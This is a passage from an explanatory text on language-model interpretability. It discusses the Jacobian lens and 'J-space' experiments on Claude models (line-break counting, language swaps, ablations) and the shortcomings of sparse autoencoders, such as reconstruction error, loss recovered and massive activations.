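In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens fails to decode what is there. The second explanation is plausible because J_ℓ approximates all the remaining layers with one average linear map, and the early layers have the most layers after them. The lens vectors in early layers also lie in a small part of the residual stream, so the lens can't detect anything outside that part.

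One experiment suggests that the boundary reflects a change in the model's processing and isn't just a side effect of the method. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a numerical blend of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other once the blend passed a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the lens, yet the abrupt switching begins where the lens starts to give readable words. But the result leaves open whether the earlier layers are empty or just unreadable, because an early layer that represents a smooth blend of France and China still represents both countries.

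### One structure or many useful directions

Butlin and colleagues accept that the paper has found representations the model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each through separate mechanisms. The lens would still find them all, since each makes some word more likely. To call them a unified system, Butlin and colleagues would want to see shared machinery that controls what enters the system and how it affects the rest of the model.

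Gurnee and colleagues did find one candidate, a group of attention heads that copy lens vectors between token positions unusually strongly and faithfully. Disabling the top 1% of heads by this measure left 67% of the lens's top 25 words in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after disabling randomly chosen heads. It also reduced how often the model reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because the scores used to choose the heads are averages over many lens vectors, and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

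The distinction affects how far a coverage result generalises. If the J-space is one system, a test on two-hop geography questions gives some evidence about other reasoning that uses it. If it is a collection of separately useful directions, each kind of task needs its own test.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts readouts for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the invited responses, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

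*JLence*, an independent GitHub project, tries to rebuild the lens and its experiments from the written description alone, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. In one check, it nudges activations and finds that the change in output matches the Jacobian's prediction to within about 1–2%. This confirms that the project computes the derivatives correctly, but it doesn't show how much of a model's reasoning passes through the J-space. Measuring that requires swaps and clamps like those on Sonnet 4.5.

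Model size could complicate any such comparison. Lens swaps on two-hop prompts worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large production models and don't know whether small ones have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none. A weaker result on a 2-billion-parameter model would therefore not refute the findings on Claude, but a similar result would show that they don't depend on Claude's size or training.

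## Line breaks and fluent Spanish: computations the lens does not carry

Two-hop questions suit the Jacobian lens because the model has to work out an intermediate answer and then use it for whatever the question asks next. Many other tasks work differently. In some of the experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 clearly uses information that the lens doesn't show. In others, the lens shows the information, but changing it there doesn't affect what the model does.

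### A count that never appears

Many of the texts that models train on have a fixed line width, including source code, old emails and court rulings. To continue one, the model has to start each new line in the right place, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already has. The input doesn't contain this number, because it consists of tokens, which vary in length and aren't labeled with their lengths.

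Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model eleven such passages with three different requests. It had to continue the passage, state a character count, or give only the first letter of that count. The first-letter request requires the number, but the model never writes it. They looked for two-digit numbers and number words among the lens's top three tokens at every position. They also swapped lens coordinates so that every count in the forties became the matching count in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

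| Request | Numbers in the lens | Response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right column | Same column |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, so this one was slightly imprecise. The other passages followed the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

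When the model continues the text, it breaks lines in about the right place, which indicates that it is counting, but the lens shows no sign of this. A readout can therefore omit information that the model uses in its computation.

The main evidence for this conclusion is that the model succeeds while the readout is empty. The swap adds limited support, because exchanging the two numbers changes almost nothing if the activation contains almost none of either.

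The lens can show character counts in other circumstances. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told the model to count silently while reading, "forty" appeared at the end of a 40-character line, along with near misses such as 39 and 41. The result depended heavily on the instruction's wording. With Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings.

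Grammar gives similar results. In one example, the model had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. It answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions unless the model was asked to name it.

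To measure this more directly, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built probes for four properties, including verb tense and programming language, and removed each probe's J-space component. Real past-tense sentences raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Conversely, telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations, but the Python probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, so the instruction had not noticeably changed how the model represented the code.

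### Spanish, visible but unused

The clearest case of a visible but unused concept comes from eight short passages, each in a language the text never names. With a Spanish passage, for example, the model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task.

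Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. The model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Its answers also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and, for the currency before the euro, from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, which should not have stood out if the model was treating the passage as French.

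This is a stronger test than the swap in the line-break task, because the lens did show "Spanish" and the same swap changed other answers. The result indicates that the word at those positions doesn't keep the model writing Spanish, though a reader of the lens would naturally think so after seeing it appear just before the model continued in Spanish.

The swap covered only the question, so the lens coordinates in the passage kept their original values, and the model can still attend to the passage when continuing it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that continuation uses J-space content stored at the passage's tokens. A swap at every position, like the one in the line-break task, would have tested that too.

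Dehaene and colleagues describe the J-space as selective, in that information used only for routine tasks doesn't seem to enter it. That fits the character counts but not the language names. "Spanish" was in the lens while the model continued the passage, even though the continuation didn't seem to depend on it there. A lens reading shows whether a concept enters the J-space, but not whether a task uses it from there.

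Even when a task uses a concept, the effect of removing it depends on the layer. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in the early workspace layers didn't affect the model's ability to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Across the 63 items, the early representation seems to help the model avoid saying the word, a role that can't be inferred from seeing "France" in a list.

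### How a model keeps count

The lens can't show where the missing character count is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced it through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using other methods. One of their examples is a text about chemical elements, wrapped at 50 characters per line. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. In a version where the next word is "tin", the line comes to 46 and the word fits.

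Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. The simplest way to store the count would be along a single direction, with the activation extending a bit further for each character. The model doesn't do this, but a linear probe that assumes it does still accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the true count after layer 1.

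A curve that winds through several dimensions keeps neighbouring character counts apart without making the activation much longer. On a straight line with equal gaps between counts, the activation for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the activation for one, and the model's rescaling steps would squeeze the large counts together.

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline that starts the line. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the recent tokens, so the amount still on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this into characters at about four per token and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Different heads cover different distances. The combined output of five first-layer heads accounts for 93% of the variation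 in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

The model also needs the line width. At each newline, it stores the width of the line that just ended, along another curve. It compares the count with this width using attention heads that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head transforms the activation at the current position and the activation at each earlier position, and attends most where the dot product of the results is largest. A boundary head's transformation rotates one curve relative to the other, so that the dot product is largest when the count is slightly below the width.

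A simplified version with circles shows why this works. Put each count i at the angle iδ on a circle, and each width k at the angle kδ, where δ is a small fixed step. If the head rotates the counts by five steps, the dot product is

cos((k − i − 5)δ)

which is largest when k − i = 5. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline when five characters are left, whether the lines are 40 or 140 characters wide. If both numbers were stored along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

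The real curves are more complicated, but the measurements fit this picture. Before the transformation, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, the best-aligned pairs have a cosine of almost 1, and in those pairs the count is a little below the width. A single head gives similar output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

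About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the room left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary achieves an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen place where a newline comes next above one where it doesn't 91% of the time.

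Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Removing the curve's subspace at an early layer substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line after "called". Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, drew the attention of some counting heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The "@@" also misled the model when it was asked to compare line lengths, which suggests that the model uses the same early counting to break lines and to answer questions about their length.

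This would explain the empty lens readings fairly well. The count forms in the first two layers, long before the lens produces readable words, and later heads use it to compute the remaining space without needing a number word. But neither study checked whether Sonnet 4.5 counts the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku, or measured how much of the curve lies in the J-space.

Finding out this much about one behaviour took a great deal of work. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues started with probes and interventions and made little progress. They didn't know to distinguish line width from character count, didn't expect the width to be stored only at newlines, and assumed that each number lay along a single direction. They got further with a learned dictionary of 10 million features. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines until the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known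 widths. They still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

Outsiders can study some of this on open models. Even tiny language models learn to break lines, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues have shared maps of the computation for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Running the Jacobian lens on those models could show whether the count is missing from the readout during line-breaking and appears when the prompt asks for it.

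### Removing the strongest lens directions

The swaps change one concept at a time. To see how much the model depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most strongly active lens vectors at each token position. They did not remove components for tokens that were among the model's ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because doing so might only have stopped the model from saying an answer it had already worked out. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation differ in the range of layers they cover.

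Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It affected next-word predictions on ordinary text much less, and most stayed close to the original model's. Those that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its predictions were more generic.

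They then tried fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a reference:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, locating an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Fell well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
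| Much smaller with written steps than without | School maths problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

By this count, seven of the fourteen tasks clearly depend on the directions the ablation removes, and five clearly don't.

The two versions of the maths test differ only in whether the model writes out its working. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 silently, the model must reach 21, then 42, then 49. On Opus 4.5, these numbers rise to the top of the lens in that order, with 42 about eight layers after 21. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the difference between the versions to mean that removing the lens vectors for 21 and 42 takes away results the silent calculation still needs, whereas once the model has written "21", later positions can read it back from the text through attention and the J-space no longer has to hold it.

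The design of the ablation probably contributes as well. When the model is about to write "21", that token is among its most likely next tokens, so the ablation spares it. The ablation can remove the same number when it is an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out. Writing out the steps therefore protects them both by putting them in the text and by making them outputs that the ablation spares.

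The ablation spares only candidates for the next token, which also makes the table harder to interpret. In all five tasks that survived, the model chooses from a few options or copies from a passage, while the seven that collapsed require it to come up with the words itself. Someone writing a sonnet or a translation often has words in mind well before writing them, and the lens is designed to pick up words that the model may say later. The ablation can therefore remove a planned rhyme several words before it is due. Some of the damage to longer outputs may come from this rather than from lost reasoning. It can't explain the two-hop results, though, because there the answer is usually the next token, which the ablation spares.

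### Whether "automatic" predicts anything

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use "automatic" to describe tasks a model can still do without the J-space, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, though they note that this would only partly match human automaticity.

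If we adopt that definition, the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space can't be false, because we call a task automatic or flexible depending only on whether it bypasses the J-space, however difficult or routine it looks. The definition is acceptable, but we can't use it to predict whether an untested task will use the J-space.

Our intuitions about which tasks are automatic don't predict very well which ones depend on the J-space. Noticing a foreign sentence in a passage and answering "yes" to a question about it seems fairly deliberate, yet swapping the language name didn't affect it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mention one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing. Multiple-choice exam questions fit that description, but trivia questions mostly test recall too, and performance on those collapsed. Perhaps many trivia questions take more than one step,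 or perhaps the lack of answer options matters. Language models have the most practice at predicting ordinary text, yet some of those predictions also depend on the J-space.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues offer a non-circular criterion. They propose that the model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an operation that the context specifies. By this criterion, line-breaking doesn't need the J-space, because a character count always goes to the same place and the boundary heads can be specialised for it. But finding the first letter of the count is an unusual operation, so the model needs the number in a more general format. The researchers say they don't know how widely the criterion applies and can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

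To make such predictions, we would need to measure some property of a task before applying the lens, such as how often the task occurs in training. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work that found line-breaking among the 400 most prominent skills of a model with only 70 million parameters. We could test the effect of practice by repeatedly training a model on a task that currently depends on the J-space, such as giving the first letter of a character count. If practice makes a task independent of the J-space, swapping the number in the lens should gradually stop changing the answer. If the swap still changed the answer after thousands of examples, practice alone would not be the explanation. The answer matters because training can also make misconduct routine.

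Another possible test is whether tasks interfere with each other. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and silently solve an arithmetic problem, the concept and the arithmetic rarely appeared in the lens at the same token. We could ask the model to silently solve a problem while it continues text with a fixed line width. If line-breaking doesn't need the J-space, the breaks should stay in the right place. A task could fail this test even if swaps had no effect on it, so the test would not depend on the definition.

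### Why a failed swap is hard to interpret

A failed swap may mean that the computation happens elsewhere, or that the lens vector doesn't match the direction the model uses. The number words in the 192-swap experiment, where every swap failed at normal strength, show how hard it is to tell these two explanations apart.

Besides countries and number words, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested months and animals. They asked four questions about each category and used the same swap for all four.

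Swaps between months or between animals worked in 34 of 96 trials, and month swaps worked more often than animal swaps. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original item, but the answer for the new one often appeared further down its list. More swaps worked at double strength, so some of the failed swaps were just too weak.

Suppose the direction the model uses for "three" has a cosine of 0.3 with the lens vector for "three", and an activation contains 10 units along the model's direction. The lens vector registers only 3 units. Removing those 3 units removes only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 units along the model's direction, leaving 9.1, and the model still computes with "three". Doubling the strength of the removal leaves 8.2. The lens shows the concept weakly and the swap fails, even though the model is using an ordinary representation of the number.

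Suppose instead that the model has separate circuits for each use of a small number, and that the 3 units along the lens vector are a by-product that later layers ignore. The lens reading would be the same, and the swap would fail again. We would expect weak readings to go with failed swaps in both cases, so we can't use that link to tell which is true.

While Sonnet 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped 42 for 63, which made 70 (63 + 7) the most likely answer. Swapping 21 for 63 led to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The lens vectors for these numbers therefore match something the model calculates with. But swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 had only a partial one. The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space, although a poor match between the lens vectors and the model's representation of 4 and 17 could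 produce the same result.

These results are only weak evidence that numbers the model has calculated are easier to swap than numbers it has read in the prompt. They include just one arithmetic problem, and the country names swapped almost perfectly even though they also came from the prompt.

A better test would swap along a direction that doesn't come from the lens, such as a probe for "three" built the same way as the earlier one for China. If the same swap changed the answers to all four questions about numbers, the model would have a general-purpose representation of "three" that the lens vector doesn't match. If each question needed its own direction, separate circuits would be the better explanation.

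## Sparse autoencoders: what the reconstruction leaves behind

The Jacobian lens takes its directions from the model's vocabulary, so it has trouble with anything that lacks its own token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations, without anyone choosing beforehand which concepts to look for. It also reconstructs the activation from the features it finds, so we can subtract the reconstruction from the original and study what is missing.

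### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder scores every feature in the dictionary against the current activation, and all but a few of the scores then become zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each surviving feature by its score and adds up the results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write a common version as

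z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation, b is a learned constant and z is the list of scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constant so that the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² becomes small on average. Older SAEs do without TopK and add a penalty for the sum of the scores, which has the side effect of shrinking the scores of features that are rightly active. (A transcoder is a close relative that predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input.)

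Nothing in this training refers to meaning. Researchers hope that when only a few features can be active at once, the most efficient way to rebuild activations about the Byzantine Empire is to have a feature for it. Good reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but we would learn nothing from it.

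The three arrows from the first section make a dictionary small enough to check by hand. In this example, the encoder scores an activation by measuring it along each arrow, and TopK keeps the two highest scores (k = 2). If the activation is the sum of the first two arrows, the scores are ½, ½ and −1. TopK keeps the two halves, so the reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as the activation, and the squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. A trained encoder makes smaller errors, but it still has to get the amounts right for every combination of features with a single matrix multiplication.

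After training, the features are numbered directions without labels. To label one, researchers usually show a language model some texts in which the feature is active and some in which it isn't, and ask what the active ones have in common. The labels can be wrong even when they score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic test gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop", because the score depended much more on catching the feature's active cases than on avoiding false alarms.

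Someone who reads the labels instead of the activation can miss things for three reasons. The reconstruction may differ from the activation, some active features may have no label or a wrong one, and the model may represent something for which the dictionary has no feature. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example of the third from Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million entries, of which only about 12 million were in use, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

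A missing feature normally adds to the reconstruction error. But if the dictionary has a broader feature, such as one for places in London, that feature can reconstruct part of what is missing. This makes the error smaller, but the reader learns only that the text is about London.

### How 97.5% recovered can be a large loss

The usual causal test of an SAE is loss recovered, the fraction of the loss increase from ablating an activation that is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the activation set to zero is 10.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, the SAE recovers (10.0 − 2.2)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%.

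That result looks nearly perfect because the comparison is with a loss of 10.0, which a model would get by guessing at random among about 22,000 tokens. Almost any copy of the activation would beat that. A more informative measure is how bad the remaining 0.2 is for a language model.

Scaling laws offer one way to answer. When developers train similar models with more and more compute, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, which we can approximate as

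L(C) = aC^(−α)

where C is the training compute and a and α are constants fitted to the data. To convert the added loss into compute, we find the smaller amount C′ at which an ordinary model would have a loss of 2.2:

C′/C = (2.0/2.2)^(1/α)

With α = 0.05, this is about 0.15. The model with the SAE inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 15% of the compute, so the "missing 2.5%" is equivalent to 85% of the training compute. The share is this large because, with this α, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so a 10% rise in the loss undoes almost three doublings. With α = 0.1, the same rise in loss would leave 39% of the compute, so the conversion's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the scaling law.

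In 2024, Gao and colleagues published an estimate of this kind for an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. By the usual measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, a figure they gave only in a footnote.

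The 10% figure comes from one SAE at one layer of GPT-4, which is now an old model. It doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features, because two models can have the same average loss and fail on different things. An SAE might lose many rare facts while keeping the grammar that a small model also learns.

Later work has mostly reported the loss itself, or the share recovered, without converting it to compute. The share recovered is also a poor measure of the features themselves. In one set of results from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a tenfold larger training budget raised loss recovered only from 97.2% to 97.7%, while a score for feature absorption worsened from 0.89 to 0.81. Absorption means that a general feature, such as "starts with S", doesn't activate on certain words because a more specific feature activates instead. These SAEs also weren't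 very sparse, with almost 2,000 features active at once.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reduces the added loss directly by briefly fine-tuning a finished SAE. Small corrections applied to the SAE's output gave about 60% of the same improvement, and combining the two methods brought little more. A correction computed only from that output can't restore information the output lacks, so at least some of the added loss must come from information that is present in a form the later layers handle badly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the SAE unchanged and trains small additions to the model's layers so that they work better with the SAE's output. This also lowers the loss, but the SAE's account of the original model remains as incomplete as before.

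### What the error is made of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" to mean the variance that SAEs fail to explain. They studied how much of the error is a simple function of the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B running on ordinary text, and calculated the error x − x̂ of publicly released SAEs on each one. They then fitted a single matrix B to predict the error from the activation, and tested it on held-out activations.

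Error that is linearly predictable from the activation is a sign of missing features, while nonlinear error must come from something else, such as a threshold below which a feature is dropped. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for some direction d of length 1. An activation with 4 units along d leaves an error of 4d, and one with 7 units leaves 7d. A matrix that measures the activation along d and returns that much of d predicts both errors exactly. Now suppose the dictionary has the feature but leaves it out of the reconstruction whenever its strength is below 1. The error is 0.9 at a strength of 0.9 and zero at 1.1, and no matrix can reproduce that jump.

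The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. The error's squared length was even easier to predict from the activation, with a single linear probe accounting for 70–95% of its variation. The copies were about 10% shorter than the originals, but this doesn't fully explain why the error is predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1, and the actual cosine was about 0.5.

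Engels and colleagues define the nonlinear error as the share of variance that remains unexplained even after adding the matrix's prediction to the copy:

nonlinear share = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15% linear and 15% nonlinear. A larger dictionary leaves 20%, of which 15% is still nonlinear and 5% is linear. The error is smaller but harder to predict, as they found. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. Allowing more features to be active also reduced it.

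This may explain an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that their formula for how the error falls with dictionary size fitted much better when it included a constant that no dictionary size removes. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or some structure that doesn't break down into a few features. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated their curves, some linear error remained even for very large dictionaries. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

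The model seems to use the nonlinear part of the error. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the copy, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences support the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small and come from a single starting SAE.

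Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, the same step-by-step search that the J-space measurements use. Gradient pursuit would get the two arrows in the example above exactly right, but on real activations it reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A poor encoder is therefore not the main cause of the unexplained variance, and the main cause is still unknown.

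Researchers have also disputed whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. An early study found that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same length did. Follow-up work replaced the random changes with steps from one real activation towards another, and the gap disappeared. Activations hardly vary along most random directions, so the model barely reacts to changes in those directions.

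### Dictionaries for a single subject

If missing features cause the linear error, an SAE trained on a narrower range of text should have less of it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs only on medical text, using the same Gemma 2 models, layer and dictionary sizes as some publicly released general SAEs. On medical text, their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the general ones and recovered more of the loss. Less of the remaining error was linearly predictable.

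This fits the missing-feature explanation well. With the same number of entries, the medical dictionary could include features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while many of the general dictionary's features on these texts were for words such as "often" and "used". But the comparison favours the medical SAEs, because the general ones were trained on all kinds of text and then tested on medical text. The medical training data was also narrow. About 183,000 of the roughly 195,000 examples came from one set of medical entrance exam questions, and all of them had the same format. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but their results don't establish that, because the nonlinear error remains and exam questions cover only part of medicine.

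Narrow training also makes the dictionary more likely to lack features for anything outside its subject. O'Neill and colleagues mention a related case in which SAEs trained on chat data had features for a chat model's refusals, but SAEs trained on general text did not. The training text therefore partly determines what the readout can show, and a researcher who doesn't know what to look for can't be sure of choosing the right text.

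### Most of the active features have no label

We learn little from even a nearly perfect reconstruction if we can't interpret its features. In Munigety's study of the Mary-and-John task, the full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance at the last token in layer 9, but the fifteen name features explained 30.7%. About 87 features were active on a typical prompt. The other 69 percentage points come from uninterpreted features, which Munigety suggests might represent the place, the object or the sentence's structure.

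The two figures should be compared with care because they count features differently. Each of the fifteen features responds to one name, so probably only one of them is strongly active on most prompts. Munigety also let the selection change from prompt to prompt, always taking the features with the highest scores. Selected this way, one feature explained 25% of the variance, ten explained 84% and twenty explained 95%. If a single feature explains 25% at best, then 30.7% is a respectable result for fifteen name features, with perhaps one active at a time. They seem to capture the largest item in each activation and leave dozens of smaller ones unexplained.

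The selection also missed relevant features. When Munigety tried names that had not occurred in training, none of the ten most selective features was the strongest for any of them. One feature responded most to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another to Lucy and Emma, and a third to Peter and Paul. The SAE had learned these broader features, but a search for features tied to the sixteen training names did not find them. The 30.7% therefore depends on the search method as well as on the model and the SAE.

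Researchers usually can't label an SAE feature from the words it promotes, since few features in the Jacobian lens experiments pointed clearly to particular words.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Activations sometimes contain a few enormous values in a handful of dimensions, mostly at particular tokens such as the first one in a text. Early layers write these massive activations, and later attention heads attend to those tokens when there is nothing useful to copy from other tokens. The values vary so much between tokens that they can dominate a variance calculation.

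Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most, held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct this direction almost perfectly and get an excellent reconstruction score while doing badly on the rest.

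If w is the direction's share of the variance, and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

share unexplained outside the direction ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the main direction holds about 97% of the variance, and the SAE explains 99.6% of the total. Nearly all of the missing 0.4% falls in the other 3%, so the SAE leaves about 13% of the variance there unexplained. The gap is much larger in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33.0% unexplained outside the main direction, about 890 times the error one would expect from the overall figure.

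Massive activations also distort ablation results. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same data with different random starting values, and ranked the features by how much removing each one harmed the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is surprising, because one would expect the features that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find again.

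This happens because an SAE can build one long arrow out of different sets of pieces. To make 100 units east, it might add a feature that gives 50 east and 30 north to another that gives 50 east and 30 south. The north and south parts cancel, so the copy is perfect. A second training run may find a different pair. Removing one feature takes away 50 units east, but it also leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. Delisle and Tan tested the two effects separately in four models, and the sideways part alone caused 88–100% of the damage. The high importance scores came mainly from how the SAE had split the arrow, so it would have been a mistake to treat the top features as the concepts the model relies on most.

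To fix this, they remove the dominant direction before passing the activation to the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The new SAEs also did up to 44% less harm to the models' predictions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third, leaving more than a fifth of the variance there unexplained. In the other models tested, that error fell by less than 5%. Removing the distortion therefore mostly reveals the true size of the error and only partly reduces it.

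Not all published percentages have this problem. Delisle and Tan recalculated the scores of several released SAEs and found that the error outside the main direction was only 2–5% larger than the reported error for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that Engels and colleagues used. It was about twice as large for Gemma Scope 2 and almost a hundred times as large for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope figure returned to normal when they excluded the 0.8% or so of activations with extreme lengths, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Munigety's 99.7% comes only from the last token of each sentence, so a contrast between first tokens and later ones can't have inflated it. The uniformity of the sentences is a more likely reason for the high score.

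### Detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones

Although SAEs are incomplete, they could still be the best available tool for some jobs. One way to find out is to compare them with other methods on a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose concept detection. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page, and tried to answer them from the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

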